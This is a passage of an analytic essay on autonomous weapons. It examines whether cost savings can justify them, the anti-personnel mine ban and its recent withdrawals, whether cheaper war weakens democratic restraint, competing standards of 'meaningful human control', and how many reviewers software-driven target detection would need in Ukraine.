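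The case is harder when a state saves the money years before the attack. Suppose it buys 10,000 autonomous drones without a radio link because the link costs extra. In war, its commanders say that checking a target just before impact wasn't feasible. They are right, but only because their government chose not to pay for the link. Article 57 addresses people who plan or decide upon attacks, which doesn't obviously include officials deciding what to buy. Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. That check should identify a weapon that nobody could use lawfully, but it doesn't oblige the state to buy the safest one available.

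The other rules limit how much the state gains from this. "Feasible" qualifies the precautions, but not the bans on attacking civilians and on causing them excessive harm. If the commanders expect their drones to cause excessive harm without a final check, they have to keep them on the ground, just as List could have withdrawn. The law is less certain when an attack would satisfy both bans but would have been safer with the link. Money may then affect how much care the attacker owes, though the extent is disputed.

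### The ban on anti-personnel mines

Anti-personnel mines are among the cheapest weapons an army can buy, and most states have renounced them. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the mine ban treaty in December 1997, promising "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer these mines. Since then, 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines. These countries had already paid for the mines, so keeping them would have cost little.

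The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that their victims set off. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that this includes "non-persistent" mines, which don't stay active indefinitely. The ban doesn't cover anti-tank mines, which a person's weight is not supposed to trigger.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania submitted their withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia, but the other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow this. The United States had never joined, and in December 2025 Pete Hegseth cancelled a 2022 American policy restricting mines.

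The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that the treaty still has 162 members and that Lebanon recently joined. It also reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028.

These withdrawals would count against the claim if the governments had accepted mines because they were cheap, but their main stated reason was defence. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, the ministers cited Russian aggression and asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border. In *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, Stubb based his decision on defence needs. The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*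 quotes Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, as saying Poland had "to use all means to deter Russia". He added that it would lay the mines only if there was a realistic threat of attack.

Cost was part of the case for anti-personnel mines, at least in Finland. United24 Media's *Finnish government moves to reinstate anti-personnel mines to boost defense capabilities* quotes an argument that mines are "economically effective" and suit Finland's terrain. The Wilson Center's *Debate Over Ottawa Treaty Resurfaces in Finland Amid Russian Aggression* reports that Finnish opponents of the treaty called mines a "cheap and effective" deterrent on an 800-mile border.

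But mines were already cheap when Finland joined the treaty in 2012. The threat from Russia changed after that. The ICRC's *Why Nordic governments must uphold the global ban on anti-personnel mines* (2026) quotes the Finnish government's proposal to withdraw, which said that the military significance of mines was largely the same as before Finland joined. According to the ICRC, the proposal did not suggest that their effects on civilians had changed either. This is close to a real reversal test, because the policy changed while the weapon stayed cheap.

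Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk* (2025) notes that Finland and Poland both delayed joining because they wanted their armed forces to be confident of finding alternatives to mines. Each then destroyed about a million mines. A sceptic could object that they accepted the ban when they thought they could do without mines, and left when they thought they couldn't. That may be how governments behave, but neither the 122 signatures nor the five withdrawals prove whether mines are permissible.

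The case for leaving the Ottawa mine ban treaty therefore depends on whether anti-personnel mines help defend a country. Radio Canada International's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns* reports the Finnish military's assessment that mines would slow an attacker, reduce Finnish casualties and be simple for conscripts to use. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* quotes Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, who said that during Poland's withdrawal nobody produced data showing that such mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. Postimees' *Anti-personnel landmines in Estonia* cites Martin Herem, a former commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, who considers anti-tank mines, which the treaty already allows, more effective for slowing an enemy.

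Mines also harm civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that landmines and other explosives left behind by wars killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and The National reports that 84 percent were civilians. Myanmar and Syria had the most casualties, so the total is a poor guide to the harm a mapped and guarded minefield in Finland would cause. But European Leadership Network's *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* considers the security argument for leaving unjustified, because the harm to people far outweighs the mines' limited military use.

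The purchase price of mines can also be misleading, because the army that lays a minefield may pay very little while farmers who can't use their land and the people who clear it bear costs for decades. Postimees reports that even Estonian military engineers find it difficult to estimate what clearance would cost. According to Global Rift, mines and unexploded ordnance may contaminate about 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine.

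### Money that could save lives

The best objection to the claim is that it treats money as separate from human welfare, when a state's money buys body armour, ambulances, air-raid shelters and hospitals. When an army spends twice what it needs to on an attack, it gives up whatever the difference would have bought (the opportunity cost), and somebody may die for lack of it. If lives matter morally and money saves lives, then a saving matters morally too.

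A saving doesn't need to be huge to matter. If operators earn American pay, making 10,000 hits with perfect autonomous drones would cost $3.2 million to $4.4 million less than making them with terminal guidance. That would pay for roughly 24 to 32 years of health care for a soldier with several severe injuries. Real drones would save less, but even a tenth of the money could pay for a lot of medical supplies.

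Whole economies also face opportunity costs. The Conversation describes them as a choice of "guns over butter" and says that the Soviet Union spent around 25 percent of its budget on defence in the early 1980s. The article blames the country's economic collapse on this spending. That explanation is too simple, but a state can weaken itself by spending too much on weapons.

The objection matters most for a poor or outnumbered state. If a poor country rejects a cheap weapon, it may have to go without, whereas a rich country can buy an expensive one. If the poor country's enemy has three times as many soldiers, it might lose a town and everyone in it without the cheap weapon. Such a country may also have to choose between drones and hospitals, and people who have never faced that choice would find it easy to say that cost is morally irrelevant.

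Cost also raises a question of fairness. Tragbar, in *The Challenge of Autonomous Weapons for War Termination*, warns that if war comes to depend on who can afford autonomous weapons, perhaps only economically strong countries will be able to fight "clean" wars. Strict rules seem to favour rich countries if fighting cleanly costs more.

The objection is right that money matters, but it succeeds only by appealing to what money buys. The supporter now argues that using the weapon will save patients, protect soldiers or prevent a defeat, and that this justifies whatever harm it does. This is a better argument than saying the weapon is permissible because it is cheaper, but it needs evidence beyond the weapon's price.

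A supporter of full autonomy who argues that the money saved could treat patients has to show that the government would spend it on them, and not on another fighter jet. The supporter also has to count the people the weapon would kill by mistake, including those on the enemy's side. Only the additional saving over terminal guidance counts in favour of full autonomy.

Suppose an outnumbered army captures a thousand enemy soldiers. Killing them would free fifty guards for the front and enough money to run a field hospital, which would save two hundred lives. Most people would accept that the hospital would do great good and that the army desperately needs the money, but they would still say that this doesn't give the army a right to kill the prisoners.

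Fairness between rich and poor armies doesn't make a weapon permissible either. A poor army may have to take fewer precautions, since fewer are feasible for it, and its richer allies have a good reason to give it more precise weapons. But a farmer doesn't lose his protection from attack because the army shelling his village is short of money. The claim that an outnumbered country can't survive without autonomous weapons is about defence, and its truth depends on military evidence rather than on the weapons' price.

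### Where consequentialists and defenders of rights still part

Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so they hold that enough benefit can in principle justify any kind of harm. On their view, the third premise is strictly false. Suppose a cheap weapon kills five more civilians a year than an expensive one, and the government spends the savings on clinics that save twenty people. If nothing else differs, a consequentialist should prefer the cheap weapon. If the savings shrink until the clinics save only three people, a consequentialist should prefer the expensive one. The amount saved can therefore change which weapon is preferable, but only by changing how many people live or die.

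This argument is harder for a government to use than it looks. A consequentialist gives each of the five civilians the same weight as each of the twenty patients, even if the civilians live in the enemy's country. Governments that go to war usually give more weight to their own citizens, and a government that does so can't claim that it is simply saving the most lives.

Many consequentialists would also want a firm rule against attacks on civilians, with no exception for savings. Commanders under pressure tend to exaggerate what they will gain and overlook harm they won't see. Once one side makes an exception, the other will probably copy it. A consequentialist can therefore support the same laws as someone who believes in rights. The two differ over cases where everyone is certain that breaking the rule would save more people.

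Defenders of rights start with the person the weapon would harm. A civilian has a claim not to be attacked, and can't lose it because strangers would benefit from the money. Most defenders of rights do accept some risk to civilians from attacks on military targets, because otherwise they would have to reject almost all modern war. Cost can affect how much an army must do to reduce that risk, as it does in the law on precautions. A defender of rights would therefore judge the example of the five civilians by how they died. If they were unintended casualties of attacks that met the legal rules, the cheap weapon might be acceptable. If the weapon killed them because it attacked anyone who moved, the clinics wouldn't excuse the killings. Some defenders of rights would allow an exception to prevent an enormous catastrophe, but not to relieve a tight budget.

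Consequentialists and defenders of rights can disagree about fully autonomous weapons even if the machines make no more mistakes than people. Suppose a fully autonomous drone kills exactly as many civilians as a piloted one and costs less. A consequentialist who expects no wider harm from it has no reason to pay for the pilot. A defender of rights might say that people are entitled to have a human being decide whether to kill them. If they have that right, the saving doesn't compensate them for its violation, because the money goes to the state that is attacking them. If there is no such right and the drone breaks no other rule, the army may as well buy the autonomous one.

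## What happens when war becomes cheaper

Cheap weapons can lead armies to launch more attacks, and they may also lead governments into wars they would otherwise have avoided. On this view, governments and voters hold back from war partly because of its cost, so a weapon that makes war cheaper weakens that restraint.

### The people who fight and pay

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of this argument in 1795, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (2010, in Jonathan Bennett's translation). In a republic, he argued, the citizens decide whether to go to war, and they are naturally very cautious because they would have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. But a ruler who owns the state can start a war for trivial reasons, because he gives up none of his banquets, hunts or country houses.

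A weapon that replaces soldiers spares citizens from having to fight, and a cheap one reduces what they pay for the war. The damage and the debt remain, although a strong country that fights abroad may suffer little damage at home.

But Kant also thought that an expensive peace could cause war. States with standing armies keep trying to outdo each other until peace becomes more of a burden than a short war, and then one attacks to get rid of the burden. A cheaper army could therefore remove one motive for war while weakening a restraint on it. Kant offered no way to tell which effect is larger.

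### Voters who can pass the bill on

Jonathan Caverley, an American political scientist, argues in *Democratic Militarism* that Kant's cautious citizens stop being cautious when the typical voter neither fights nor pays much. A democracy can fight with people or with equipment. Soldiers may come from any family, but the rich pay most of the taxes that buy equipment. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, explains that the voter in the middle of the income scale earns less than the average, because a few very high incomes pull the average up. When equipment replaces soldiers, some of the burden of war moves from this voter to the rich, so she supports more force than she would if she bore an equal share. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else covers the loss.

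Suppose a country has five households, which earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $350,000 a year. A war would cost $50,000 and be worth $5,000 to each household, so the country as a whole would lose $25,000 by fighting it. A 10 percent income tax would cover the cost. The three poorest households would pay $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000, so each would gain more than it paid, and the households would vote for the war by three to two. If the country used conscripts instead, and every household bore a burden worth $10,000, all five would vote against it.

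Caverley warns that a democracy may fight very expensive wars when they are cheap for the deciding voter. If he is right, robots could make a democracy more willing to go to war even if they cost more than the soldiers they replaced.

Some of his evidence shows only that many voters hardly notice a war. In a 2011 poll, after ten years of fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, half of Americans said the wars had made very little difference to their lives. In 1957, 51 percent of French respondents called the Algerian war the most important problem for France, but only 9 percent called it the most important problem for themselves and their families. In about two years, France had increased its spending on that war nearly eightfold but its troops only two-and-a-half-fold.

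Polls that compare richer and poorer voters are closer to a real test. In *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism*, Caverley reports that people's relative wealth predicts their support for defence spending in several democracies, and that relative income helps explain Israelis' willingness to use force. Holland (2014) introduces an interview with Caverley in *Does Rising Inequality Make a Democracy More Warlike?* and reports his conclusion that working-class and poor voters are now more likely to favour military action. This fits his theory, but rich and poor voters differ in many ways besides how much tax they pay.

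In *The Myth of Military Myopia*, Caverley (2010) takes Vietnam as his main historical case. He argues that voters accepted a strategy based on firepower, even though it was less likely to win, because it cost them less. The strategy is usually attributed to the army's bureaucracy and culture. Caverley acknowledges that the war killed more than 47,000 Americans in combat, so heavy spending on equipment did not come close to eliminating the loss of life.

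He also writes that democracies won 62 percent of their wars against other states, while other governments won 40 percent. Against insurgents abroad, he puts democracies at only 47 percent and other governments at 58 percent. But the counts in his chart give 55 percent for democracies against insurgents and 53 percent for the others, so the contrast only weakly supports the theory.

### Taxes and debt

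Kant wanted to forbid states from borrowing to fight each other, because easy credit makes war easy. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, develops a modern version of this worry in *Paying for War* (2019). She explains that citizens feel a war tax during the war and can easily connect the two. They ask whether the war is worth the money, and leaders who need their votes have a reason to end it. She quotes a Washington Post article about a First World War tax that the average citizen noticed from his toothbrush in the morning to his pyjamas at night. Debt comes due later, mixed with the state's other borrowing, when the leaders who chose the war may have left office.

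Vietnam was the last American war with a war tax. The Bush administration cut taxes and borrowed all the money for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*.

Kreps and Gustavo Flores-Macías tested the idea in survey experiments in the United States and Britain. In one comparison, reported in the Daily Kos blog post *When people have to pay a discrete tax to fund it war is less popular*, support for a war fell from 51.7 to 43.6 percent when respondents learned that taxes would pay for it. In a follow-up question to the Americans, taxes reduced support by 12 percent and casualties reduced it by 20 percent. If those answers are a good guide to behaviour, sparing soldiers weakens restraint more than saving money does.

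The historical evidence is harder to interpret. Kreps points out that democracies' wars have become longer as war taxes have disappeared, though she accepts that other causes contributed. She attributes the disappearance partly to nuclear weapons, which made great powers keep their wars limited, and limited wars need less revenue. Governments may therefore have dropped war taxes because the wars were small, which wouldn't explain why the wars lasted so long. Vietnam also lasted for years despite a war tax and a draft.

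Cost restrains people much less when they feel threatened. Kreps writes that during the Second World War, Americans said they were willing to pay more tax than the government asked for. In *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, Maxey (2025) reports that 88 percent of Americans approved of military action in Afghanistan after ground troops went in, and 72 percent supported the war in Iraq when troops entered in March 2003. The restraint probably matters most in small wars that a strong state could easily avoid, which are the wars Caverley mainly tries to explain.

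### Do drones make people readier to fight?

If fear of casualties holds voters back, they should support an attack more readily when drones carry it out. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) tested this on more than 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant read one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories combined three methods (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) with four goals, such as fighting terrorists or stopping mass killings, and about 300 people read each one. The drone stories stated that no American military personnel would be at risk.

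Participants preferred drones to ground troops for every goal, and to piloted aircraft for every goal except stopping mass killings. But the effect was small. Average support for every method stayed between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve", and the difference in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the difference between male and female participants. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but would rarely make an unpopular war popular. In *Prone to Drone*, Shelby also found in a series of experiments that people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and were therefore more willing to support the use of force.

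Even the small effect may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. Leaders may choose drones for conflicts that are especially dangerous for troops, so participants who read about a drone strike may have imagined a different conflict from those who read about an invasion. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) repeated the study in three new experiments and told participants that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Support no longer differed between drones and ground troops. Walsh worked on both studies, so he was partly correcting his own result.

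None of these experiments tested autonomous weapons. Walsh and Schulzke argued that autonomy can't increase support by saving more soldiers, because the pilots of American drones are already far from the fighting. That is true of a Reaper pilot in the United States, but an autonomous drone might save the life of a Ukrainian operator near the front. Ukraine, however, is fighting an invader and isn't choosing whether to start a war.

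Autonomy could also affect decisions in ways these studies couldn't detect. Participants judged a single planned attack, whereas a government that no longer needs an operator for each drone could launch thousands. Participants also knew about the attack in advance. Kreps quotes Barack Obama admitting that the precision and secrecy of drone strikes can shield a government from the scrutiny that sending troops invites. An autonomous campaign would need fewer people, so fewer could object or tell a journalist. These are reasons to worry, but there is no good evidence yet of how much they matter. Surveys of Americans are also little help in predicting what states will do if their rulers can ignore public opinion.

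### A weapon that feels no guilt

War can also cost the attacker something emotionally. Hereth and Evans (2023) argue in *Make Them Rare or Make Them Care* that autonomous weapons remove this cost. They imagine an autonomous aircraft that bombs a military target and kills five civilians as a side effect. The aircraft feels nothing, so the moral cost falls only on the dead civilians and the people who loved them. Hereth and Evans consider this unjust. Their argument depends on four premises, of which the last is implicit:

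1. Those responsible for unjust harm to others ought to share in its costs.
2. Feeling guilt or grief about the harm is a way of sharing them.
3. A machine can't feel guilt or grief.
4. Nobody else on the attacking side feels them in the machine's place.

People can doubt the second premise, because a pilot's guilt does not help a bereaved family, who may need money or an apology more. The third premise is true of any drone in service today. But the fourth is the weakest, as the example of artillery shows.

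An artillery shell can't feel guilt any more than an autonomous drone can. Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, describes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum how an officer asks for fire, a fire direction center checks the coordinates, and a gun crew fires. The crew may never see the people they hit. If the officer bears some of the moral burden by feeling guilty when he reads about five dead civilians, an officer who launches an autonomous drone can too. If that guilt isn't enough, much ordinary artillery fire is unjust for the same reason, which few people who accept modern war would believe.

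A remotely piloted drone does better than artillery at making attackers share the moral burden of an attack. Its pilot is safe but may watch the target for hours and then see the bodies. Sharing that burden therefore depends more on how much attackers learn about the harm they cause than on how far they are from it.

The risk raised in the objection is still real. An officer who sends drones to attack any vehicle in an area doesn't know which vehicles the drones will hit, and if he sends hundreds, perhaps nobody will look at the results. An army could reduce this risk by making commanders review the footage of every strike.

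People at home can also share the moral burden, if they know about it. Good Authority, a political science website, reports research in which support for drone strikes fell from around 52 percent to between 27 and 29 percent when the questions mentioned possible harm to non-combatants. That drop is far larger than the change Walsh and Schulzke found when they replaced ground troops with drones.

Hereth and Evans think their objection leaves armies with a dilemma. Machines that could feel guilt would also be able to suffer in war, which would defeat the purpose of using machines to reduce risk. Limiting autonomous weapons could mean more dead soldiers and failed missions. But if a commander's guilt counts, armies can instead make sure that the people who order attacks find out what happened.

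### Lost machines, cheap defence and body armour

Machines cost money, so a government may hesitate to lose them. Bogosian argues that if a state minded losing its robots as much as its soldiers, robots would give it no extra reason to fight, but he accepts that governments may care far more about soldiers' deaths than about lost robots. Assuming that half of all war deaths are civilian, he calculates that robots would increase total casualties only if states counted the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of everything they lose in a war.

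Replacing soldiers with machines could reduce total deaths but increase civilian deaths if it made wars more common. Suppose ten wars each kill 50,000 soldiers and 50,000 civilians. If machines replaced every soldier and the number of wars rose to 15, total deaths would fall from 1,000,000 to 750,000, but civilian deaths would rise from 500,000 to 750,000. A person who cares most about civilians would have good reason to object to this change.

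The reply also fits badly with the argument from cost. Supporters of that argument say that machines are much cheaper than soldiers, but the cheaper a machine is, the less a government minds losing it. A state that might think hard before risking a billion-dollar uncrewed ship won't hesitate to risk a $400 drone.

Cheap weapons can also prevent wars if they mainly help the defender. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke 2018) explains that two states can avoid war if there is a deal that both prefer to fighting, and that high costs of war make such deals easier to find. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 20. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both should prefer a deal that gives each of them more than 30. Any division that gives the attacker between 30 and 70 does this.

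If drones reduce the attacker's cost to 5, it will want at least 45, and the range shrinks to between 45 and 70. War is still avoidable, but the two governments have less room to misjudge each other. If cheap defensive drones instead cut the attacker's chance of winning to 30 percent and raise its cost to 35, it can expect 30 − 35 = −5 from a war, so it should not attack even if it gets nothing. Interceptors that shoot down incoming drones probably have this effect. A long-range attack drone is useful to both sides, so its effect is much harder to predict.

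Bogosian's strongest reply is that the same reasoning would ban body armour and medics, which also make war less deadly for the side that has them. It seems monstrous to let soldiers die so that politicians will be more careful. Kant would have had some sympathy with this, since he objected to states using men as mere tools by paying them to kill or be killed. A defender of the cost objection can answer that a leader who sends soldiers in body armour must still expect some of them to die, while one who sends only machines does not. This difference is real, but it is one of degree, and it applies to remotely piloted drones as much as to autonomous ones. Banning only autonomous weapons would therefore do little to restore leaders' restraint.

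Kreps recommends direct war taxes, which would give voters a reason to pay attention to a war whether soldiers, pilots or machines fought it. She admits that this is politically almost impossible. Discussing polls in Britain, France and the United States, she puts support at about 20 percent.

### When the rival buys the same machines

Rivals can also use up the savings that made autonomous weapons attractive. Suppose two hostile states each spend $100 billion a year on crewed forces of equal strength, and autonomous weapons can then provide the same strength for $50 billion. Each state can keep its present strength and save $50 billion, or spend as much as before and double its strength. Suppose also that being twice as strong as its rival is worth $80 billion to each state, and being half as strong is as bad as losing $80 billion. The table shows each state's gain in billions of dollars,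 with state A's first.

| | B saves | B doubles its strength |
|---|---|---|
| **A saves** | 50, 50 | −30, 80 |
| **A doubles its strength** | 80, −30 | 0, 0 |

If B saves, A gains 80 by doubling its strength and only 50 by saving. If B doubles, A breaks even by doubling too and loses 30 by saving. So A should double its strength in either case, and the same is true for B. Both end up spending $100 billion, and neither is safer from the other than before, but a war between them could now be twice as destructive.

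This result depends on how much each state values an advantage. If being twice as strong were worth only $30 billion, each would do better to save the money, whatever the other did. Friendly neighbours can therefore keep most of the saving, but bitter rivals may keep none of it. A planner who multiplies the saving per drone by the number of drones, without considering what the enemy will buy in response, may overestimate how much the state will save.

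Rival states can keep matching each other after a war begins. Tragbar discusses the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf's view that a state must end a war when the expected moral costs become far too great for its aims. If autonomous weapons kept those moral costs low, she argues, the war could become a technological war of attrition. A state that bought machines to save money on soldiers might then spend the savings replacing machines for as long as its enemy did the same.

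## Human control, and when it exists only in name

An army that buys cheap drones by the hundred thousand has many more attacks to decide on. Governments at the Geneva talks broadly accept that people should keep control of those decisions. But if software picks a target every few seconds and a soldier presses a button each time, he is approving attacks without controlling them.

### Three standards

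"Meaningful human control", a phrase used by campaigners and many governments, means that people must have enough knowledge, time and power for an attack to be their own decision. No treaty defines the phrase, so people disagree about how much is enough. The standard applies to what happens in an attack as well as to the weapon, so a well-designed drone can fail it if its crew is too busy to look at the screen.

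In Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense requires weapons to be designed so that users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The rule is about design, so a weapon can satisfy it even if its commander never exercises that judgment. Judgment is also weaker than control, because a commander exercises judgment when he decides to launch a drone, even if he cannot control it afterwards. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, pointed out that the directive's 2023 edition again left "appropriate levels" unexplained. Human Rights Watch also found the wording ambiguous, though it welcomed the recognition that human judgment matters.

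The phrase dates from 2012, and CNAS (2023) called it a "centerpiece" of the American position at the United Nations. It may not survive the directive's next revision. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and remove "unnecessary barriers" to fielding weapons quickly. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) dated the order to 5 June and warned that a rapid revision could curtail human judgment over the use of force.

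The December draft from the GGE on LAWS has a third standard, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission. Someone should be able to switch it off in time, or it should be able to disable itself. These measures are much more concrete than the American phrase, but they are recommendations because the draft uses the word "should".

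The draft treats control as a way to ensure that attacks comply with the law. A government that believed its weapon could comply by itself might therefore argue that the context called for very little control. Delegates were still debating the meaning of the phrase in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that follows the talks. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reported that some participants wanted people always to keep judgment and control over a weapon's critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommended putting "human" before both "judgment" and "control", presumably so that nobody could claim that software provides the control.

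Tan observed in Just Security that people often use such phrases interchangeably. They shouldn't, because the same weapon can meet one standard and fail another. The table applies each standard, in what seems its most natural reading, to five invented cases.

| Case | Meaningful human control | US directive | Geneva draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radar-hunting munition circles over empty desert for 20 minutes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
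| A sentry gun fires at soldiers in a cleared strip of land while a guard watches and has time to stop it | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| A drone attacks tanks in a set area for two days, with no limit on their number | Forbidden | Allowed if officials think the commander's judgment at launch is enough | Excluded |
| An operator picks a target for a homing missile on a display too poor to show what it is | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered |
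| An operator approves one of the software's targets every five seconds, and a piloted drone strikes it | Forbidden | Allowed | Not covered |

Only meaningful human control rules out the hurried approvals in the last row. The other two standards are about weapons, and the weapon in that row is an ordinary piloted drone. The Geneva draft is the strictest about the sentry gun. Under it, states should use autonomous weapons only against "military objects", which on its face excludes soldiers. Human Rights Watch apparently doesn't rely on that reading, because it still wants an explicit ban on systems that target people. The American phrase covers semi-autonomous missiles that the Geneva draft leaves out, but it is hard to think of a weapon that the American phrase forbids and meaningful human control allows.

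### What control consists of

An officer who sends a drone to destroy tanks has to know how the drone behaves, for example that it sometimes mistakes a combine harvester for a tank. He also has to know what it is likely to find in the area and whether anyone lives there. Testing and training can teach him about the drone, but however carefully he checked the area, his knowledge of it goes out of date if a column of refugees arrives an hour after launch.

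Operators need time to use what they know. No fixed number of seconds guarantees control, because an operator with 30 seconds and a clear picture may decide better than one with an hour and a blurred photograph. But an operator with only two seconds can do little more than react to what the software shows.

An operator who notices a mistake also has to be able to stop the attack. The Geneva draft would instead accept a weapon that destroys itself after an hour. That limits the harm a lost drone can do, but it doesn't help refugees who arrive after ten minutes.

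A person can have the knowledge, the time and the stop button and still lack authority. Suppose an analyst sees that a target is probably a school bus, but her orders are to approve everything that the software rates above 90 percent. She is in the loop, but whoever wrote the orders made the decision. Similarly, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) argues that when an army's procedures tell people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions made at senior levels and not from the operator's psychology.

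An army can't make up for lacking one of these conditions by providing more of another. An operator with a stop button still has to see the target to know when to press it, and can't stop the weapon if the radio link fails. But a crew can sometimes meet the conditions without watching the weapon until impact. The crew of the munition over the desert can know at launch that the area is empty and will almost certainly stay empty for 20 minutes. Over a town, the same crew would need a working link.

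### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires a weapon's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for the results.

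Suppose a commander sends the radar-hunting munition over a city. She wants to destroy air-defence radars, but not if that means killing patients. The enemy has put a radar on a hospital roof, and the munition detects only the radar's signal, so it dives at the hospital. It fails the tracking condition because it would have dived whether the building was a hospital or an empty warehouse. It would still fail if she had approved the dive after seeing only the signal.

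If she understood this limitation and launched anyway, the tracing condition holds, because a person who knew what the munition could do made the decision. If the manufacturer had told her the munition could recognise hospitals, the condition would fail for her, although it might hold for an engineer who knew the claim was false. An army can therefore meet one condition without the other.

This account explains why a person's presence at the last moment does not guarantee control and is not always needed for it. Its weakness is that tracking comes in degrees. No weapon responds to every fact that a decent commander would care about, and a bullet responds to none of them after it leaves the barrel. With a rifle, the soldier does the tracking just before he fires. The longer a weapon operates by itself, the more of the tracking its sensors and software have to do, and it is disputed whether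 they can.

### A new target every 50 seconds

Ukraine's Avengers platform shows that software can find targets faster than people can examine them. The usual figure of 12,000 detections a week comes from the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. That is about one detection every 50 seconds, day and night.

If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 12,000 detections, the work would take 2,000 hours. Fifty people could do that in a 40-hour week. They would cost about $8 million a year, at the generous American estimate of $159,000 each. That is 0.3 percent of what Ukraine set aside for one-way attack drones in 2025, so an army that can buy the drones can also afford the reviewers.

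Ukraine is short of people as well as money. The Cipher Brief reports that its frontline units have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. But reviewers can work far from the front and don't need to be fit enough for the infantry. The number of reviewers is also small by the standards of this war. Ukraine's mobile machine-gun teams, which chased incoming drones by searchlight, used about 50,000 people, according to RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* (2025), a commentary by its land-warfare specialist Jack Watling.

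Fifty people may be too many, because the 12,000 are detections, not attacks. If Ukraine struck a tenth of them, and only those needed a full review, five people could manage it. Fifty may also be too few, because Ukraine has expanded its automated detection since Vialko's *Ukrainian Armed Forces identify 12,000 targets weekly using AI* reported the figure in September 2024. According to an August 2026 ministry release cited by Janes, a defence publisher, a newer detection system trained with the Avengers Labs platform processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month.

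Detections also arrive unevenly. Fifty people on 40-hour weeks provide about 12 reviewers at any moment, who can examine 72 detections an hour, while an average hour brings 71. If an enemy offensive quadruples that rate for one hour, 214 detections will still be waiting for review. With almost no spare capacity, the reviewers would need more than two weeks to clear them, and by then most of the vehicles would have moved. An army that wants a proper review during an offensive needs either several times the staff required for an average hour or a rule against attacking anything nobody has examined.

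Cursory review at this volume is therefore partly a staffing choice. Armies have a strong motive to keep staff numbers low, since one attraction of the software is that it needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that the American 18th Airborne Corps, using a system called Maven, matched the targeting performance of a cell from the Iraq war with 20 people, while the earlier cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff. That doesn't prove that the 20 reviewed targets badly, but if each had to examine as many targets as a hundred people once did, they would have much less time for each one.

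### When waiting may cost lives

Adding operators allows more decisions to be made at once but doesn't make any single decision faster. Suppose 75 drones approach a base over five minutes, and an operator needs 15 seconds to approve each interception. One operator can approve 20, which leaves 55. Four operators can approve them all. But if each drone appears over a ridge only eight seconds before the last moment at which an interceptor can reach it, no number of operators could approve an interception in time.

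The Cipher Brief defends Ukraine's Octopus interceptor by arguing that waiting for approvals can kill more soldiers and civilians than letting a supervised weapon fire under rules that people set beforehand. Mass attacks are a real danger. The first time Ukraine lost a Patriot, an American air-defence system, Russia had sent 75 drones at it in succession. RUSI reports that the defenders shot down 73, but the Patriot still suffered damage.

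The Cipher Brief's claim that Octopus works without individual approvals is less certain. RUSI describes the interceptor more narrowly, as using image recognition to guide itself to the target in the last phase of flight. Ukrinform's *Octopus interceptor drone proves its effectiveness in combat conditions* quotes Ukraine's General Staff on an "automatic target-tracking module" but gives no information about who approves an interception. Both descriptions would fit a semi-autonomous weapon that a person sends after a particular drone.

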